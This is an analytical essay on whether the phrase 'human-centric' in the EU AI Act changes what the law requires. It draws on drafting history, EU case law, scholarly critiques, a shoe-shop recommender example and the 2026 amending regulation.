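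The substitution weakened the recital. Parliament's sentence on autonomy would have given some support to an objection that a particular system takes decisions out of people's hands. It is harder to object that a product is not a tool, or that nobody ultimately meant it to increase well-being. The negotiators also dropped the word "primarily", which had suggested that the needs of society come before those of the seller. The Presidency's analysis of January 2024 does not discuss the change. One guess is that the governments disliked a sentence that seemed to condemn automation as such, and another is that the negotiators chose a formula that all three institutions already knew.

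The Commission wrote in 2021 that the law supported the Union's objective of being a global leader in "secure, trustworthy and ethical" AI. Parliament added the aim of promoting "the AI made in Europe". In the final text, as the European Commission's *Recital 8* shows, that aim became promoting "the European human-centric approach to AI". The negotiators may have taken this wording from Parliament's Article 4a, which refers to a "human-centric European approach". Like "made in Europe", it is meant to distinguish European AI from everyone else's, much as the Commission had hoped to do with its 2019 brand.

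The sentence also has two footnotes, which the Commission supplied before the phrase was added. One refers to the European Council, the meeting of national leaders, which in October 2020 called for global leadership in AI. The Commission cited the leaders only for that call, but a reader of the final version could easily think they had also endorsed the human-centric approach in the same passage. The other footnote refers to Parliament's resolution of 20 October 2020, which the Act credits with a request to protect "ethical principles", not with the phrase itself.

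### How Article 4a became a recital

Parliament's Article 4a, which set out general principles for all AI, took up ten rows in the November table, all marked red. The Council's text had no equivalent and used the number 4a for a provision on general-purpose AI. None of the six questions the Presidency put to the ambassadors that month concerned Parliament's principles, and its January analysis, which covers fourteen topics, does not mention their removal.

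The reasons again have to be inferred. Parliament had already written that applying the principles would not create new obligations, so its negotiators could give up the article without losing much and concentrate on biometric surveillance and general-purpose models. The governments may have seen little use in a "best efforts" duty that applied to everyone and that authorities could hardly enforce.

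Most of the text survived in recital 27. The recital begins by recalling the expert group's 2019 guidelines and their "seven non-binding ethical principles", which the guidelines had called requirements. It then explains the principles largely in Parliament's language. Under the first principle, AI systems "are developed and used as a tool that serves people", whereas Article 4a said "shall be developed and used". Recital 27 attributes this wording to the guidelines, but the sentence comes from Parliament's amendment.

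Recital 27 names seven principles but explains only six. The missing explanation is for accountability, which Parliament had left out of Article 4a. The drafters seem to have taken the list of names from the expert group and the explanations from Parliament, without adding an explanation of accountability.

Recital 27 also preserves two things that seemed lost. The first principle includes respect for "personal autonomy", a milder form of the idea cut from recital 6. And according to the recital, the guidelines contribute to "a coherent, trustworthy and human-centric AI", which keeps the phrase linked to a list of fairly concrete qualities. This passage shows what the drafters meant by "human-centric" more clearly than Article 1 does.

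The negotiators cut the binding link between the principles and technical standards in the third paragraph of Article 4a. Recital 27 only encourages standards organisations, industry, academia and civil society to take the principles into account "as appropriate" in voluntary best practices and standards. Under recital 7, the common rules for high-risk systems should also take the 2019 guidelines into account, but those are the Act's own rules, which the legislature had by then finished writing.

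## Whether the phrase changes what the law requires

The Act uses "human-centric" in one article and several recitals, and EU courts treat articles and recitals differently.

*Nilsson* (C-162/97) began in a district court in Helsingborg, Sweden. According to the European Court of Justice's *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), Gunnar Nilsson had four cows inseminated with semen from Belgian Blue bulls that Per Olov Hagelgren had bought in Belgium. Prosecutors charged both men and the inseminator with acting without authorisation. They also relied on a Swedish ban on breeding that is liable to make animals suffer, because Belgian Blues carry a gene for excessive muscle growth. But an EU directive barred member states from blocking the use of such semen once another member state had tested and accepted the bulls. The Swedish court asked whether the directive's preamble allowed exceptions for animals with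 an undesirable pedigree, even if they met the conditions in the binding text.

The Court said that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify departing from the provisions that follow it, according to a summary on Lexploria, a legal research service. By the same reasoning, nobody can breach recital 6 of the AI Act, which says that AI should be a human-centric technology.

The same judgment shows that a law's purpose can help answer a question its text does not expressly settle. The Swedish court had also asked whether a member state could require a licence for insemination at all. The Court looked at the directives' aim, which was to remove breeding rules that hindered trade in semen, and at how fully they had harmonised the subject. It concluded that Sweden could use a licence to check that inseminators were qualified, but not to control the genetic quality of the animals.

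The Court of Justice generally reads a provision's wording together with its context and the aims of the law, and those aims can lead it away from what the wording suggests. In *Fellinger* (1980), a man who lived in Germany had lost his job in Luxembourg. The wording of the EU regulation pointed to his last German wage as the basis for his unemployment benefit. The Court read the regulation in light of the treaty's aim of free movement for workers and chose the Luxembourg wage.

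Article 1(1) of the AI Act is not part of the preamble, so the rule in *Nilsson* about preambles does not apply to it. A court may use it to interpret the rest of the Act. But it imposes no duty on any company or authority, so it can only affect a case through another provision. It also lists several aims that can conflict. In a dispute over an unclear duty, a software company could cite "promote the uptake" to argue for a lenient interpretation, while the person affected could cite "human-centric" from the same sentence to argue for a strict one.

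### The case that the phrase adds little

A court interpreting "human-centric" would find no definition in the Act and several in the older documents. *Reflections on the human role in AI policy formulations*, a study of national AI strategies, found the concept "not univocal" in the EU's own strategy papers.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who sat on the expert group that wrote the 2019 guidelines, called the term "anachronistic" and the idea behind it "both trivially true and dangerously ambiguous" in *The European Legislation on AI* (2021). In his view, the idea is trivially true because any technology ought to serve humanity, and ambiguous because "human-centric" sounds like "anthropocentric", and the planet has already suffered from people's belief that everything exists for their use.

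The first point matters most for the law because, if every technology should serve people, an inspector cannot use the word "human-centric" to tell a product that complies from one that does not. Floridi was writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, two years before Parliament put the phrase into Article 1, and he was criticising the vocabulary, not the law. In the same passage he called the underlying vision "sound", because the Commission also valued AI as a means of protecting the environment.

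Krištofík goes further and argues that the EU defines the human being in opposition to the machine, and that this opposition is outdated. Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems, assumes a person who stands outside the system, understands it and controls it. Many machine-learning systems are too opaque for that. Krištofík would prefer the law to treat people, machines and the environment as parts of one network. Article 14 would then require transparency from developers, continuous monitoring and a shared understanding among everyone involved, and depend less on one person approving each output.

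Krištofík cites Floridi to support the claim that the opposition is outdated, but in his letter Floridi objects to the term on environmental grounds instead. He also praises the Commission for treating AI as a tool and for leaving all responsibility with the people who make and use it, which is close to the division that Krištofík wants to overcome.

A footnote in Krištofík's article also needs correcting. It says that "environmental protection" was one of the last additions to Article 1(1) and does not appear in earlier versions. The exact phrase was a late addition, but Parliament's clause of June 2023 already protected "the environment". This matters because Krištofík complains that the law treats environmental impact as an afterthought.

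Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the expert group, and Karen Yeung, one of its members, argue in *The European Union's AI Act* that the law "may deliver far less than it promises" for fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. They dismiss Parliament's references to democracy and the rule of law as "rhetorical flourishes" because Parliament kept the product-safety approach of the Commission's proposal.

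Under that approach, most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance. They decide which risks remain acceptable, sign a declaration and put the CE mark on the product, usually without an independent check. Technical standards fill in the details. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law, so the standards are likely to become binding in practice. Smuha and Yeung doubt that the engineers who write them can turn a right such as non-discrimination into something measurable.

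They support their doubts with evidence from other products. In a study of toy safety, Derek Larson and Sara Jordan found that recalls over two years were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where makers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. Differences in how authorities look for unsafe toys could explain part of that gap. In the PIP scandal, about 40,000 women in France received breast implants filled with industrial silicone. A reputable German certifier had approved the maker's quality system, but the rules did not require it to inspect the implants.

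None of this concerns the word "human-centric" directly. But if Smuha and Yeung are right that the Act's principles will remain "primarily aspirational", the phrase in Article 1(1) is among the most likely to remain so, because it has even less support elsewhere in the Act than the reference to fundamental rights, which at least appears again in the rules on risk.

### The case that the phrase can guide interpretation

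Despite these objections, Krištofík regards the human-centric approach as important for interpreting the Act. A judge could use the principles in recital 27, and the 2019 guidelines behind them, to explain "human-centric" in Article 1(1). Doing so would not contradict any article, so *Nilsson* would not prevent it.

Smuha and Yeung themselves use the Act's purpose to settle an unclear rule. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, but its third paragraph covers only risks that better design, development or information can reasonably reduce. A provider could conclude that it may ignore a serious risk that nobody knows how to reduce. Smuha and Yeung argue that the legislature's intent supports another reading, under which a provider may not sell a system with an unacceptable risk of this kind. They cite Article 2 for that intent, but Article 2 sets the law's scope,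 and Article 1(1) would support their argument better. The relevant words in Article 1(1) are "a high level of protection", which would support the same reading even if the clause did not mention human-centric AI.

Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024), six human-computer interaction researchers at the University of Lübeck, make a stronger claim for the phrase itself. In *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*, they conclude that human-centred design has become a requirement of European law. They quote the purpose clause beside the duty to make high-risk systems open to human oversight, and read the two together as a demand for AI that people can understand and control.

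They also explain what such a requirement would involve. People can oversee a system only to the extent that they can perceive, understand and predict how it processes information. An explanation on the screen may not help, because too much information can lead users to accept a result without checking it. A company could also use explanations to make a system look more accurate than it is. Because properties such as usability depend on who uses a system, for what purpose and where, a company would have to test oversight with real users and could not assess it from the software alone.

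This gives "human-centric" a meaning that an inspector could apply. Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants. A recruiter can overrule any score but has only ten seconds to review each one and isn't shown the reasons for it. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, and the provider could argue that the override button is enough. A court that read Article 14 together with the purpose clause, recital 27 and the Lübeck group's research would have good grounds to disagree.

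But it could probably reach the same result without the phrase, based on the word "effectively" and Article 14's aim of minimising risks to fundamental rights. "Human-centric" would be a supporting argument. The Lübeck group, writing before the text was final, also relied on a duty that applies only to high-risk systems. They summarise the law as placing no new requirements on minimal-risk systems, although the purpose clause covers the whole Act. The duty in their account therefore comes from the oversight rule, and the phrase helps to explain it.

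*We're only human after all*, a critique of human-centred AI, describes the approach as the basis for the Act. It quotes von der Leyen's statement that the Act would contribute to global rules for "human-centric AI". Her statement is good evidence of how the Commission presents the law, but a court would give it little weight compared with the Act's text.

### A shop's recommendation system

A more ordinary product is a harder test of whether the phrase changes what the law requires. Suppose an online shoe shop uses AI to rank its stock for each visitor based on their past clicks and purchases. The system is not a safety component of a product, and ranking shoes falls under none of the eight high-risk areas in Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement.

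Smuha and Yeung are nearly right that systems outside the regulated categories "do not attract new legal obligations". Public authorities only encourage voluntary codes of conduct for them, but two general provisions still apply to the shop. Article 4 requires it to take steps on its staff's AI literacy, meaning their ability to use the system with some understanding. Article 5 bans it from using certain manipulative techniques or exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. These bans apply only where there is significant harm, so persuading a customer to buy more expensive boots would not breach them. If the shop added a chatbot, customers would also have to be able to tell that they were dealing with a machine. Data protection and consumer law apply as before.

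If the legislature deleted "human-centric" from Article 1(1), all these duties would stay the same. The deletion might matter a little in a borderline case under Article 5, for example if the system learned to push credit offers at customers in debt and a court had to decide whether this exploited their economic situation. "Human-centric" would support a reading that favours the customers, but so would the aim of protecting fundamental rights in the same sentence and the reference to personal autonomy in recital 27.

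The shop example also shows how much "human-centric" could require if it created a legal duty. Calero Valdez and colleagues cite Miller's argument that recommender systems may hamper people's ability to decide. The alternative is "evaluative AI", which gives users information and leaves the choice to them. The shop might show which pair of boots is warmer and which lasts longer, instead of putting one pair at the top. Researchers could test whether customers then make choices they are happier with, but the Act does not require the shop to consider the question.

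Parliament's Article 4a would have come closer to changing what the law requires. The shop would have had to make its "best efforts" to follow six principles, for instance by making the rankings explainable, avoiding discriminatory bias and watching for long-term effects on its customers. A customer who complained could have cited a binding article. But the article created almost no enforceable duty, so the most likely practical difference is that a cautious shop would have kept a record of its efforts.

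### The amendment of 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its first recital repeats the phrase in a shortened version of the purpose clause, which leaves out democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. All three remain in Article 1(1).

The legislature postponed the rules for high-risk systems because, it said, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for systems in Annex III, such as software for screening job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, therefore, the recruiter with ten seconds for each applicant cannot rely on Article 14, the provision through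 which the phrase is most likely to affect a case.

The shop's duties became lighter too. Article 4 used to oblige companies to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Companies must now "take measures to support" it, but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The Lübeck researchers had argued that control over AI depends partly on the education of its users. By that standard, the legislature kept the phrase "human-centric" while weakening one of the few human-centric duties that apply to every kind of AI system.

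The number 4a has also been reused. Under Parliament's Article 4a, the shop would have been expected to try to avoid discriminatory bias. The new Article 4a allows the shop to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, if strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases, but expressly does not oblige it to look for them.

The amendment made the law stricter in one respect. Article 5 now bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to providers if a system is meant to do this, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. Users breach it only if they use a system for that purpose.

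The legislature justified the ban by referring to the victims' dignity, autonomy and private life and to the rights of children, and it listed the relevant articles of the Charter. It did not use the word "human-centric" in that justification, though it is hard to think of a clearer case of putting people before technology. It also said that the ban pursues the Act's objectives, which would include human-centric AI, but its detailed reasoning rests on rights that courts already know how to apply.

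The same purpose clause has thus accompanied both stricter and weaker rules. This is some evidence that the phrase does not determine how strict the law is. Judges can still use a purpose clause to interpret the rules in force, but the legislature remains free to change those rules.

The phrase might restrain the Commission. Under a new paragraph in Article 2, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where other product laws give protection equal to the Act's, so that some high-risk requirements need not apply in full. A group that thought the Commission had gone too far could invoke Article 1(1) in court, but it would have a better argument under the new paragraph itself, which says that limiting those requirements must not reduce "the overall level of protection".

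The phrase has even less scope to change legal requirements through the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025. The legislature says in the amending regulation that such codes "have limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company complies with the law. The Commission assesses whether the code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. These include obligations on technical documentation, copyright and summaries of training data and, for the models with the greatest potential impact, also on testing, incident reports and cybersecurity. A statement in the code about human-centric AI would not add to those obligations.
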